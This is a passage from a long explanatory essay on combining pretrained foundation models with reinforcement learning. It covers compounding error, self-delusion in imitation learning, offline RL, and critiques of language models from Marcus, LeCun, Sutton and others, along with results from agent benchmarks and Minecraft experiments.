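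Interaction with an expert helps only if the learner can recover from its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes tasks in which one mistake is so damaging that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid a cost that grows quadratically with the task's length, *T*, even if the learner can consult the expert throughout. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) shows that if a single mistake can never add more than a fixed amount μ to the total cost, DAgger replaces one factor of *T* in the bound with μ. Driving meets this condition when the car can steer back after drifting toward the kerb, but not when a mistake can send it over a cliff.

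Language models also act on their own output. When GPT-3 writes a long answer, it bases each new token on text that includes its earlier mistakes. In a long computer task, a model must also deal with wrong commands it has run and files it has deleted. But the bound allows for any behavior once a model leaves the expert's path, and a model trained on much of the internet has learned from many accounts of people getting into trouble and out of it, so its losses could be far below the worst case. The risk is greatest where the training data shows only finished work, as published code often does, because the writer's corrections are missing.

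DAgger requires the program to act and a person to correct it, but it does not use a reward, so compounding error is an argument for interaction rather than for reinforcement learning in particular. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that nobody has to supply the right answer. A system that drifts towards the kerb earns less reward and can learn by trial and error to steer back.

### A model's own choice as false evidence

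More and better recordings reduce drift because they reduce ε, but a different problem remains no matter how much data a model has. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traced it to a difference between watching someone choose and choosing for oneself. The DeepMind team included Scott Reed and Nando de Freitas, who later developed Gato.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show only which box the expert opened and what was inside. In these recordings, the opened box always contains the prize.

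When the model is only predicting the expert's behaviour, it makes no errors. It gives each box a probability of one half. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random according to those probabilities. If it picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, because people who open box 1 in its data find one. The true chance is one half, since the model's choice carries no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

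If θ is the location of the prize, *a* the chosen box and *o* what is inside, the model uses the first of these formulas when it should use the second:

$$P(o\mid a)=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta\mid a)$$

$$P(o\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=\sum_\theta P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$$

The notation do(*a*) means that somebody set the action from outside, without using hidden knowledge. The formulas differ only in the last factor. With *P*(θ | *a*), the choice of box counts as evidence of where the prize is, and the answer is 1. With *P*(θ), the model stays as uncertain as it was before choosing, and the answer is one half.

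One wrong prediction about a box does little harm, but the same mistake can stop a system from learning during a longer task. Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert in the recordings knows which machine is best and chooses it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The model has to find the best machine for itself.

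Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 1 is the best machine as it is if machine 3 is, so the model should lower its odds on machine 3 relative to machine 1. But an expert would be six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best as they would if machine 1 were. A model that treats its own choice as an expert's therefore multiplies the odds by 6 for the choice and divides them by 3 for the loss, which doubles the odds on machine 3 after losing on it.

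The team ran three trials of 20 turns with each kind of reasoning. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two trials. In one of these, it played machine 3 on 19 turns and won only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it explored more at first and mostly played the best machine by the end of all three trials. The trials show how the problem works, but three are too few to measure how often it occurs.

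In a conversation, a language model can treat its own earlier sentences as evidence, as it would an expert's choice. Most of the sentences in its training data came from people who knew things that the text does not mention. If the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, it can then treat that guess as a statement from someone who has read the menu. Ortega and colleagues begin with an imagined chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has told it twice that the restaurant serves tacos. If developers later add a model's output to its training data, they reinforce the same mistakes.

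They also explain that the problem is small when the model can see enough to work out what the expert knew, because its choice then adds no false evidence. In the prize problem, a glass box would solve it completely. The delusion is more serious when the situation is ambiguous and the system cannot gather more information.

Their remedy is a teaching method in which the model chooses an action, sees the result and then learns what the expert would have done. This is close to DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger becomes less useful as the model gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the false evidence remains even when those predictions are perfect. The method needs a live expert who knows the hidden facts, and the team called getting the same result from recordings alone an open problem. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it treats an action as the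 system's own choice and learns only from what follows.

### Results that nobody recorded

A delivery company may have years of records in which its drivers always take the motorway on Fridays. The records show how long those trips took, but not how long the back road would have taken. A model trained on these records could predict the drivers' choices perfectly without learning that the back road is faster.

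Levine described this as the main difficulty of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn reward from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything itself. The system has to infer from what happened after one action what would have happened after another. It can sometimes guess well, for instance by using trips on the back road on Tuesdays. But Yang and colleagues note that offline methods often keep a system close to the actions in its data to protect it from bad guesses. This also makes it less likely to discover something nobody tried.

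Levine nevertheless favoured offline learning. He thought systems that learn only from live experience see too little of the world, and that a simulator teaches them little about how the real world works. He also objected that a person usually has to specify the reward by hand. He proposed a system that would set itself many different goals, learn from large collections of recordings how to reach them, and then improve with some live practice. He imagined a robot that carries out people's requests and, when idle, thinks of other outcomes and practises producing them.

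Levine expected this to produce understanding because a system that can bring about any outcome it chooses must know how its actions affect the environment far into the future. A model that predicts the next observation can do so using patterns unrelated to its own actions. Levine also acknowledged that goal-reaching methods were often unstable, and that some tasks do not amount to reaching a single outcome.

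Researchers later found a way to use recordings without action labels, such as ordinary video. *Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (2025) describes a system that infers what action probably caused each change, then uses a small number of labelled examples to match these guesses to real control signals. On simulated control tasks, it performed strongly with about a tenth as many labelled examples as methods that depend on them entirely. Passive recordings can therefore replace much of the data that researchers would otherwise have to collect through interaction, though they cannot show the result of an action that nobody took.

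How much these gaps matter depends on how well a system generalises. An engineer can predict whether a new bridge will stand without building it, because she knows the relevant physics. A foundation model may likewise have learned enough about roads and traffic to make correct predictions about the back road, but if it is wrong, the company will find out only when somebody drives there.

### Why reinforcement learning fails on its own

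Each of these problems is a reason to let a system act and learn from the results. The argument for starting with a foundation model rests on a separate problem, which is that a system learning this way has difficulty finding any reward at all.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with ten options at each, only one of them right, and the system earns a reward only if it gets every step right. A system that chooses at random will succeed on average once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion attempts a second. Reinforcement learning makes the choices in better-than-usual attempts more probable, but until the first success every attempt earns zero, so the system has nothing to learn from.

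A foundation model can make these odds far better without knowing how to do the task reliably:

| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Average attempts for one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent (random choice) | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 50 per cent | 0.0001 per cent | About 1 million |
| 80 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 87 |
| 90 per cent | 12 per cent | 8 |
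| 95 per cent | 36 per cent | 3 |
| 99 per cent | 82 per cent | 1.2 |

On a task that requires 20 correct choices in a row, a pretrained policy that chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts. Reinforcement learning can train on those rare successes, even though a person who watched a few attempts would probably conclude that the policy couldn't do the task. If this training raises the accuracy at each step to 90 per cent, the policy succeeds about ten times as often, which gives it more successes to learn from and lets it improve faster.

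The example is deliberately harsh. If the environment gave a reward after each correct step, a system choosing at random could find every right option in about 200 tries. But to set up those rewards, someone would have to know the correct steps, and for many useful projects nobody does. A real task may also have more than one route to success, which improves the odds of choosing at random. The example also leaves out the ability to notice and undo a mistake, which would help the pretrained policy as well.

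The advantage can disappear if the model lacks one essential piece of knowledge. Suppose it is 80 per cent accurate on each of 19 steps but makes the right choice on the remaining step only once in 1,000 attempts. It will then complete the task about once in 69,000 attempts. Experiments will have to determine how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it already does occasionally.

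People still make this argument now that laboratories routinely combine the two methods. Ding (2026) writes in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton doctoral thesis, that broad prior knowledge lets an agent "explore more sensibly" than one that learns from scratch. Reinforcement learning had existed for decades, but before foundation models its users usually had to start from random behaviour or collect demonstrations for each task, which helps to explain why combining the two methods became attractive when it did.

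### What a model can learn from other people's experiments

The best objection to the case for interaction is that some recorded data describes people doing experiments. A student who reads how a scientist changed one variable at a time, watched what happened and drew a conclusion can learn to run a different experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a model could do the same.

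Their first test used five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The connections changed from one episode to the next. An expert began every episode by setting each variable in turn and watching the rest, which revealed the connections. The expert then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best variable to change. The model learned only to imitate this expert and never acted during training.

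The team trained the model only on episodes where changing D had no effect on E, directly or through other variables, then tested it on episodes where E depended mostly on D. The model ran its own experiments, discovered the new connection and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward, whereas a model that had only memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. The model's choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, including repeating whatever had previously produced the highest value.

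In a harder version with ten variables, five were irrelevant in any given episode, and a signal marked the relevant ones. The expert experimented only on those. The model learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen together.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind language model trained only on prediction. They gave it a text puzzle about objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The winner was the object that was unique in one of these properties, but the model wasn't told which property mattered. It could first change an object to make it unique in, say, shape, and see whether that object won. After several experiments, it had to use the results to choose among new objects.

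The prompt contained four worked examples, and the secret property was always one of the same two out of three. Chinchilla could solve episodes where the answer was the third property, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected examples that worked well on the two familiar properties, and the model chose from a list of actions instead of inventing its own. The experiment shows that a base model can apply a method of experimenting to a new case when given considerable help, but not that Chinchilla would have started experimenting unprompted.

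These results differ from those of Ortega and colleagues because the experts in the two studies knew different things. The expert with the two boxes already knew where the prize was, and the model could not see how it knew. Lampinen's expert began each episode without knowing the connections and found them through experiments that the model could also see. Its first choices therefore reflected no hidden knowledge, so the model could copy them without mistaking its own choices for clues. Internet text includes writing by both kinds of expert. Some programmers describe each failed attempt to fix a bug, as Lampinen's expert would, and others post only the finished fix, like the expert with the boxes.

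Lampinen and colleagues weaken the third premise, which comes from Levine. Learning to control an environment may well produce an understanding of cause and effect, but their experiments show that a system can also learn how to discover causes by imitating experiments done by others. This is evidence against the claim that a model must act during training to gain this ability. The results also lend some support to Gwern's view that models learn to plan by imitating plans, although the tests used small sets of variables and few possible actions.

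The rest of the argument still holds, though some of its conclusions are weaker. The models still had to interact during testing, and in a follow-up experiment, observing the variables without changing them was not enough. The goals still came from outside, as Gao's premise implies. The first experiment also supplied near-perfect demonstrations, so it did not test what happens when the right choice appears in only 30 per cent of the records. It also did not test whether rewards could lead a model to methods its teacher didn't know, so it is not evidence for or against the hypothesis of *Reward Is Enough*. The premise that a model needs knowledge before seeking rewards becomes stronger, because a model that already knows how to experiment should find rewards sooner.

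Ngo's premise is harder to judge. Imitation did produce a general strategy, but researchers had designed the training data to demonstrate that strategy in every episode, and internet data isn't designed to do this. Lampinen and colleagues expected actively trained models to develop more robust strategies than models that only read or watch. Given their evidence, developers could hope to get some independent competence from prediction alone, and would turn to reinforcement learning to make it reliable enough for long tasks.

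## The case that text and images are the wrong starting point

Proponents of the combination position see a foundation model as a sound base that needs further training. Other critics reject the base itself because they think a system that starts from recorded text and pictures would keep its main defects even after reinforcement learning. They disagree about what those defects are. Some point to unreliable reasoning, and others to the training objective, the lack of a body or the lack of a goal. Their remedies sometimes conflict, so a result that supports one critic's view can undermine another's.

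### Fluent text and unstable concepts

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the term "foundation model" when the Stanford report introduced it in 2021. A programmer can build a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files almost perfectly. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis argued that large pretrained models, by contrast, could do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably.

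Marcus and Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. The drink looks fine, but the person has a cold and can't smell it. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. They concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what grape juice is or what it means to be dead. They listed seven things a foundation for AI would need, including keeping track of what is where, reasoning about how things relate to each other, and working out the meaning of a whole from its parts (compositionality).

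The grape juice story is weaker evidence than it looks. A story that dwells on a drink nobody can smell reads like the start of a poisoning, so even a model that could say grape juice is harmless if asked directly might reasonably predict a death. The continuation would be terrible advice, but pretraining had not rewarded GPT-3 for giving good advice. On this reading, the example supports the combination position, because further training could correct the mistake.

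They also pointed out that GPT-3 could not convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, whereas Apple's assistant Siri looks up the exchange rate and multiplies. Developers have since given language models access to search engines, databases and calculators, without needing a different foundation.

Marcus's deeper claim, made in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, is that the patterns these models learn are "superficial not conceptual". He judged human-level AI to be probably decades away. One of his examples was a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign until the driver intervened. The car could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed when the two appeared together. In 2026 Marcus was still disputing claims that AGI had arrived.

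A system with a stable concept of "on" should be able to apply it to any two objects. This is easy to test in image models, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a cup on a spoon.

### Spoons, cups and iguanas

In April 2022 Marcus and Davis tested DALL-E 2 with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. For *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022), they wrote 14 captions that they expected to be difficult and generated ten pictures for each. Five captions produced at least one completely correct picture, but no caption produced ten.

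In one of ten attempts, DALL-E 2 correctly drew an elephant behind a tree with its trunk on one side and its back legs on the other. Asked for an old man talking to his parents, it never drew two people older than him. When the caption described a couple caught in heavy rain without umbrellas, half of its oil paintings included an umbrella. It was much better at style and viewpoint, and it nearly always included every object when the caption named only two or three.

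How to score these results depends on who uses the pictures. An illustrator can choose the best of ten, so one success is enough. Marcus and colleagues thought a safety-critical system should meet a much higher standard. So should a system that works unaided, because nobody is there to discard the nine failures.

Fourteen hand-picked captions can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is. Conwell and Ullman (2022) measured it more systematically in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*. They chose 15 basic relations, eight of them physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involving an agent, such as "pushing" and "helping". For each relation, they drew random pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents, including a teacup, a knife, a robot and an iguana. This gave 75 short captions, and they kept the first 18 pictures that DALL-E 2 produced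 for each, 1,350 in all. 169 people looked at grids of these pictures and selected every one they thought matched its caption.

On average, participants accepted 22.2 per cent of DALL-E 2's pictures, with 16.9 per cent for physical relations and 28.4 per cent for those involving agents. "Touching" did best at 42 per cent, but agreement was 87 per cent for a child touching a bowl and only 11 per cent for a monkey touching an iguana. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman concluded that its successes probably came from having seen many similar pictures, and that it had not learned the relations themselves.

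DALL-E 2's design may be partly at fault. CLIP, the component that links captions to pictures, learned by matching pictures with their own captions. If a photograph showed a spoon and a cup, CLIP could usually find the right caption from the names of the objects, without recording which was inside the other. Conwell and Ullman suspected that word order only weakly influenced the result. Marcus and colleagues cite an earlier test of compositional reasoning in which neither CLIP nor any comparable model did significantly better than chance. But CLIP can't be the whole explanation, because Google's Imagen, which has a different design, drew astronauts riding horses when Google researchers asked for a horse riding an astronaut.

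### What later image models put right

DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, could draw many of the simple relations. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave it Conwell and Ullman's 75 captions, after rewording 25 because the system's content rules blocked words such as "kicking". Agreement was higher than for DALL-E 2 on every relation both studies tested. For "on", "near" and "in", it averaged over 80 per cent, up from less than 40 per cent.

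They then swapped the objects in 30 captions, so that a tiger chasing a rabbit became a rabbit chasing a tiger. Agreement fell significantly overall. It barely changed for "near" and "touching", which mean the same in either order, but fell sharply for "on", "in" and "chasing". DALL-E 3 also had difficulty with most captions that combined two relations, such as a spoon tied to a box that is near a cylinder.

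Fu and colleagues attributed the drop to how unusual the swapped scenes were, and tested this with a language model's probability for each caption. More probable captions got better pictures, but the rank correlation was only 0.09, so caption probability accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranks. The swaps are better evidence of unstable concepts than this correlation is.

Researchers have since moved on to harder tests. *Everything in Its Place* (2026) measures ten kinds of spatial ability by asking questions about each generated picture. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 60.5 per cent overall and Google's Nano Banana scored 61.7. Nano Banana's scores ranged from about 32 per cent on one kind of spatial reasoning to 82 per cent on one kind of interaction between objects. On *GenOlympiad* (2026), a set of tasks chosen to test the limits of what image models can do, Nano Banana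 scored 15.3 out of 100 under the more lenient of two scoring rules. Its successor, Nano Banana Pro, scored highest, with 40.0 under that rule and 23.9 under the strict one.

Nano Banana's two scores show how much results depend on the test. A model that scores low on GenOlympiad might still draw a box on a knife correctly, and none of these newer benchmarks repeats Conwell and Ullman's captions. Image models seem to have largely overcome their failures with common, simple relations, but they still struggle with unusual or complicated arrangements.

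The cause of the improvement is harder to identify because companies don't disclose the size of their leading image models, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of scale from that of better data or new methods. The evidence about added reasoning is more direct. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that an agent workflow, in which software manages the creation of a picture over several steps, raised a score for following complex captions from 31.7 to 52.6. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 81.0 on the same test. In the *GenOlympiad* experiments, a language model rewrote each caption before the image model saw it. This helped considerably when the picture depended on a hidden calculation or contained text, but very little with spatial and three-dimensional reasoning, where the image model still has to put everything in the right place.

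These results count against the view that models trained on recorded pictures can never learn relations. They count less against Marcus's claim that such models learn unevenly and fail on unfamiliar combinations, because DALL-E 3 improved most on ordinary scenes.

### A street map inferred from taxi routes

A picture that matches its caption is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned about the world. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues tested what a language model had learned about something with a known right answer, the street layout of New York. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the search for world models, reports that they trained the model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys. The model could give sensible directions between two places but did badly when it had to make a detour.

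Suppose drivers going from a station to a museum nearly always turn left at the bank and right at the park. A model can learn to predict those turns without learning how the surrounding streets connect. If the road by the park closes, someone with a map can look for another route, but a model that has learned only the usual sequence has no information for finding one. This difference would not show on ordinary journeys, because the model and the person with the map would give the same directions.

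The taxi model predicted well enough to be useful without learning a reliable map, which challenges Gwern's argument that a model has to understand the world to predict it well. Gwern could answer that the model's predictions were good only for ordinary routes, and that a model also trained on maps and accounts of road closures would have to learn more. The experiment cannot settle whether it would, because the taxi model learned from directions alone.

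The result is good evidence that accurate prediction can hide a poor world model, but it does not show that prediction is a hopeless base. If the system had driven through a simulated city with random road closures and earned a reward for arriving, each dead end would have reduced its reward, and reinforcement learning might then have corrected the map. The result therefore fits the combination position about as well as the case for starting again.

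### LeCun's alternative: predict what matters

Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta until 2025, argued for a different starting point. He observed that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems remained less reliable after millions of simulated trials. He attributed the difference to the teenager already having a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. She knows that taking a bend too fast is dangerous without first skidding off the road.

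In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) gave two reasons why enlarging language models would not produce artificial general intelligence. The first was that a language model can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary, but no system can do that for every possible next frame of a video. Even a 64-by-64-pixel picture, with 256 levels for each of three colours, has about 10<sup>29,592</sup> possible versions. Most differences between possible frames, such as the exact position of each leaf on a roadside tree, don't matter to a driver. LeCun's second reason was that these models can't search for the best course of action, and that giving them a new goal was "essentially impossible".

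He thought reinforcement learning was the wrong remedy because it wastes trials. A reward is a single number that doesn't indicate which change to the system's behaviour would have raised it, so the system has to find out by trying again. In the real world, that is expensive and sometimes dangerous.

LeCun's proposed system has six parts: a configurator, perception, a world model, an actor, a cost module and short-term memory. To turn left at a junction, it would work as follows:

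1. The configurator prepares the other parts for the task.
2. Perception estimates the current situation, keeping details such as the speed of an approaching car and ignoring the leaves.
3. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
4. The world model predicts what would follow. It may produce several futures, since the other car might not stop.
5. The cost module scores each predicted situation. One part of it contains fixed drives, such as avoiding damage. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate costs that will come later.
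6. The actor revises the sequence to reduce the total cost, and the system carries out only the first action or the first few. It then observes the result and repeats the process.

Short-term memory keeps track of the real and predicted situations throughout. If *s* is the situation, *a* an action, *f* the world model and *C* the cost, a simplified version of the planning problem is

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)\qquad\text{where}\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

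Every part of the system is differentiable, so it can calculate how a slight change in steering would alter the predicted cost. This lets it improve its plan before the car moves, whereas a reinforcement learning system without a world model would have to try each change.

LeCun's training method for the world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Let *x* be a stretch of video and *y* the stretch that follows. One encoder turns *x* into a summary, *s<sub>x</sub>*, and another turns *y* into *s<sub>y</sub>*. The system then tries to predict the second summary from the first, without reconstructing any pixels. An extra variable, *z*, stands for whatever the first stretch leaves open, such as which way a car will turn. Training reduces the distance

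$$D\big(s_y,\ \mathrm{Pred}(s_x,z)\big)$$

On its own, this objective could be met by an encoder that gave every video the same summary, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains how the method prevents this. Each summary has to keep as much information about its video as possible, and the second summary also has to be predictable from the first. The encoder can therefore drop the leaves, which are hard to predict, but has to keep the cars. The method also limits the information in *z*, because otherwise *z* could contain the answer.

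LeCun wanted to stack several JEPAs. A high-level one might predict that a cook making crêpes will mix the ingredients and then fry the batter, while a low-level one might predict how her hand will move over the next moment. The high-level plan would set subgoals for the low-level plan. Most of the training would come from watching video, with some from acting.

He acknowledged that he did not know whether a stacked JEPA could learn such a hierarchy from video, and he called the configurator, which has to divide a task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part. His planner would tend to choose plans whose dangers it underestimates, as would Gao's design for an agent built around a language model.

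### How LeCun's objections have fared

Of LeCun's claims, the one about goals has held up least well. People now give a language-model agent a goal in a sentence, and it can choose and carry out many steps towards it. His point about irrelevant detail is still in dispute. DALL-E 2 had already avoided part of the problem, since a diffusion model can draw a picture without assigning a probability to every possible picture. DALL-E 2's prior also predicts a compressed description of the picture, much as a JEPA does, although the decoder then fills in the pixels.

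Danijar Hafner, who led the Dreamer 4 project at Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about video. As 蒋 reports, Dreamer 4 learned a world model from recordings of people playing Minecraft, then practised inside that model until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions. It learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in a compressed form. The best public demonstration of LeCun's method is Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, which learned to predict summaries of hidden parts of a video. Its summaries have not yet been shown to be rich enough for planning in an open environment.

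Natasha Jaques, then a researcher at Google Brain, thought LeCun had left out language. In an article by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, she points out that a person who hears that a pan is hot will avoid it without touching it. Words alone change that person's world model. LeCun would reply that the listener already knows about heat and pain, but in his 2022 design he does not explain how words would update the system's world model.

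LeCun left Meta in December 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to build world models. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model but also needs other parts. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, worries that people will use "world model" as a label for everything current AI lacks.

He has also moved closer to the combination position. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) divides learning into System A, which learns by observing, and System B, which learns by acting. A controller, System M, would decide when to use each. The paper gives GPT as an example of System A and explains how observation can make learning by action more efficient by providing compact descriptions, predictions and internal rewards. This is close to Yang and colleagues' argument for starting reinforcement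 learning from a foundation model. The paper mainly objects that engineers choose the data and the order of training, and that a deployed model then learns almost nothing from experience.

### A body in the world

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley and one of LeCun's co-authors in 2026, had earlier raised a different objection in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, calling language models "castles in the air" that were useful but had no grounding in perception and movement. He drew on cognitive science's embodiment hypothesis, the idea that intelligence develops as an agent senses and acts in an environment, though he did not think AI had to copy a baby's development step by step. He objected to treating language models as the pattern for all AI research, but approved of training one large model and adapting it to many tasks.

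*The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) made the stronger claim that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment. It argued that language is only one interpretation of reality and leaves out most of the conditions that make a statement true. For example, whether someone can eat a banana depends on whether it is ripe, whose it is, whether the meal has started and whether it is made of wax. Similarly, a robot can't plan a feasible route unless it knows how much headroom it needs and how much weight the floor will bear.

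They also argued that, with no agreed test for AGI, only a robot that coped with uncontrolled, real-world situations for a long time would convince most researchers. That may be a good prediction of what would persuade researchers, but a system could have an ability before anyone was convinced of it.

*Position: A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) recounts the best-known experiment on the subject, in which Held and Hein placed two kittens in a carousel in 1963. One kitten controlled the movement and the other was a passenger, so both saw the same things, but only the kitten that moved itself developed normal vision. This is striking evidence about young animals, but it may not apply to neural networks. Lampinen and colleagues' models learned how to run experiments by imitating recorded ones, without acting during training.

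LeCun and the supporters of embodiment also disagree about how babies learn. LeCun emphasised how much infants learn by watching before they can do much, whereas Malik emphasised interaction. In their joint 2026 paper, they give weight to both. Babies learn to predict events partly by watching, but they learn to walk by trial and error and don't begin by imitating adults.

The strength of the objection depends on what counts as a body. Tan and Jaiswal allow virtual environments if the agent senses and moves roughly as a human does. Paolo and colleagues would include an internet router that senses traffic and adapts to it, and they accept that a language model could be one component of an embodied agent. Under a definition that broad, the embodiment argument is almost the same as the combination position, and an agent that learns by operating a computer could count as embodied.

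If AGI requires a physical body, the abilities of later language models don't resolve the objection, and the evidence has to come from robots. Malik's remark that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings has held up less well, because a single model can now write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss a photograph without a body.

### A model without a goal

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote *Reward Is Enough*, thinks language models are a poor starting point because they don't try to achieve anything. He made this case in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, beginning with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

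*Richard Sutton, Father of RL, Thinks LLMs Are a Dead End*, a summary of the interview, reports that Sutton rejects the claim that next-token prediction gives a language model a goal about the world, because predicting text changes nothing outside the model. Without such a goal, he argues, no action is better or worse than another, so the system has no standard by which to learn from what happens next.

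This is a fair description of a base model. Reinforcement learning supplies some of what Sutton says is missing, because a model rewarded when its program passes a test is judged by a standard outside the text. His objection is then that a system that first learns to imitate people will learn from experience less efficiently, and be more limited in what it can learn, than one that pursues goals from the start. But a system without broad knowledge would have difficulty finding a first reward, which counts against this claim. His criticism is stronger when applied to deployed models, most of which no longer learn.

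Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his estimate that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. Most of the work would then remain, but this is a more favorable view of language models than the phrase "dead end" suggests.

Sutton and LeCun are often cited together as critics of language models, but they recommend nearly opposite approaches. Sutton wants a system to learn mainly by pursuing rewards, while LeCun wants it to learn mostly by observation, so that it needs as few trials as possible. If starting with broad knowledge means reinforcement learning needs far fewer trials, that supports LeCun's view of how systems should learn, even if the knowledge comes from text.

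### Whether "general intelligence" names anything

In a 2022 exchange with Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker also defined intelligence by goals, as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. But he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, because a strategy that is clever under one set of rules can be foolish under another. He finds most accounts of AGI either circular, because they define it as being smarter than people without saying what "smarter" means, or mystical, because they imagine a power to solve any problem. He expects gadgets to keep getting better, with no single threshold at which one of them becomes general.

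Pinker's doubt is a good reason to distrust anyone who talks about AGI without saying which tasks they mean. It is a weaker objection to a definition based on human performance. A system that matches people across most cognitive tasks does not have to be all-powerful, and it could rely on many different mechanisms, as people may. Someone would still have to choose the tasks and the standard, so the boundary would be arbitrary, but researchers can measure progress towards it.

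Pinker's forecast of separate gadgets is easier to check. It fits Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which could each play only one game, but it fits GPT-3 and its successors less well, because each can do many tasks. He may be right that no single ingredient called general intelligence exists, but it doesn't follow that each task will need its own machine.

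## What reinforcement learning has added to pretrained models

If the combination position is right, a language model that has tools but no reinforcement learning in how to use them should do badly on long tasks, and adding that training should make it much better at them.

### Tools without practice

Researchers tested the first half of this prediction in 2023. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gave AI agents 812 tasks to carry out in a browser, using working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum and other websites. The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14 per cent of them, compared with 78 per cent for people. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 real problems from Python software projects and required models to change the code so that each project's own tests passed. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 per cent.

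OpenAI and Anthropic used reinforcement learning to improve how GPT-4 and Claude 2 answered people, so these were not base models. But neither company had reported rewarding its model for browsing websites or repairing software.

Some of the failures came from the way the models were tested. In the first SWE-bench tests, a model saw a selection of files and had to write the whole change at once, without running any code. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, editing and running the code, and it solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks with no further training. Improving the software around a model, called a harness, can therefore make up for some of what the model lacks, as Gao had hoped in 2020.

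Both scores have since risen substantially. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent, trained with reinforcement learning, completed 58 per cent of the WebArena tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked SWE-bench problems. The timing fits the combination position, but developers also changed the underlying models and the harnesses over the same period. SWE-bench's problems and solutions are also public, so later models may have seen the answers in training. Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning would require an experiment that changes only that training.

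### Three starting points in Minecraft

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind in June 2022, a month after Gato. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play Minecraft, where players gather materials and make them into tools. The network took the screen image as input and chose mouse and keyboard actions 20 times a second.

The internet has many Minecraft videos, but they don't show which keys the players pressed. The team therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded their actions. A first network, trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings, learned to work out each action from the frames before and after it, and got 90.6 per cent of key presses right. The team used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of internet video. The main network then learned from the labelled video to predict what a player would do next, much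 as GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token.

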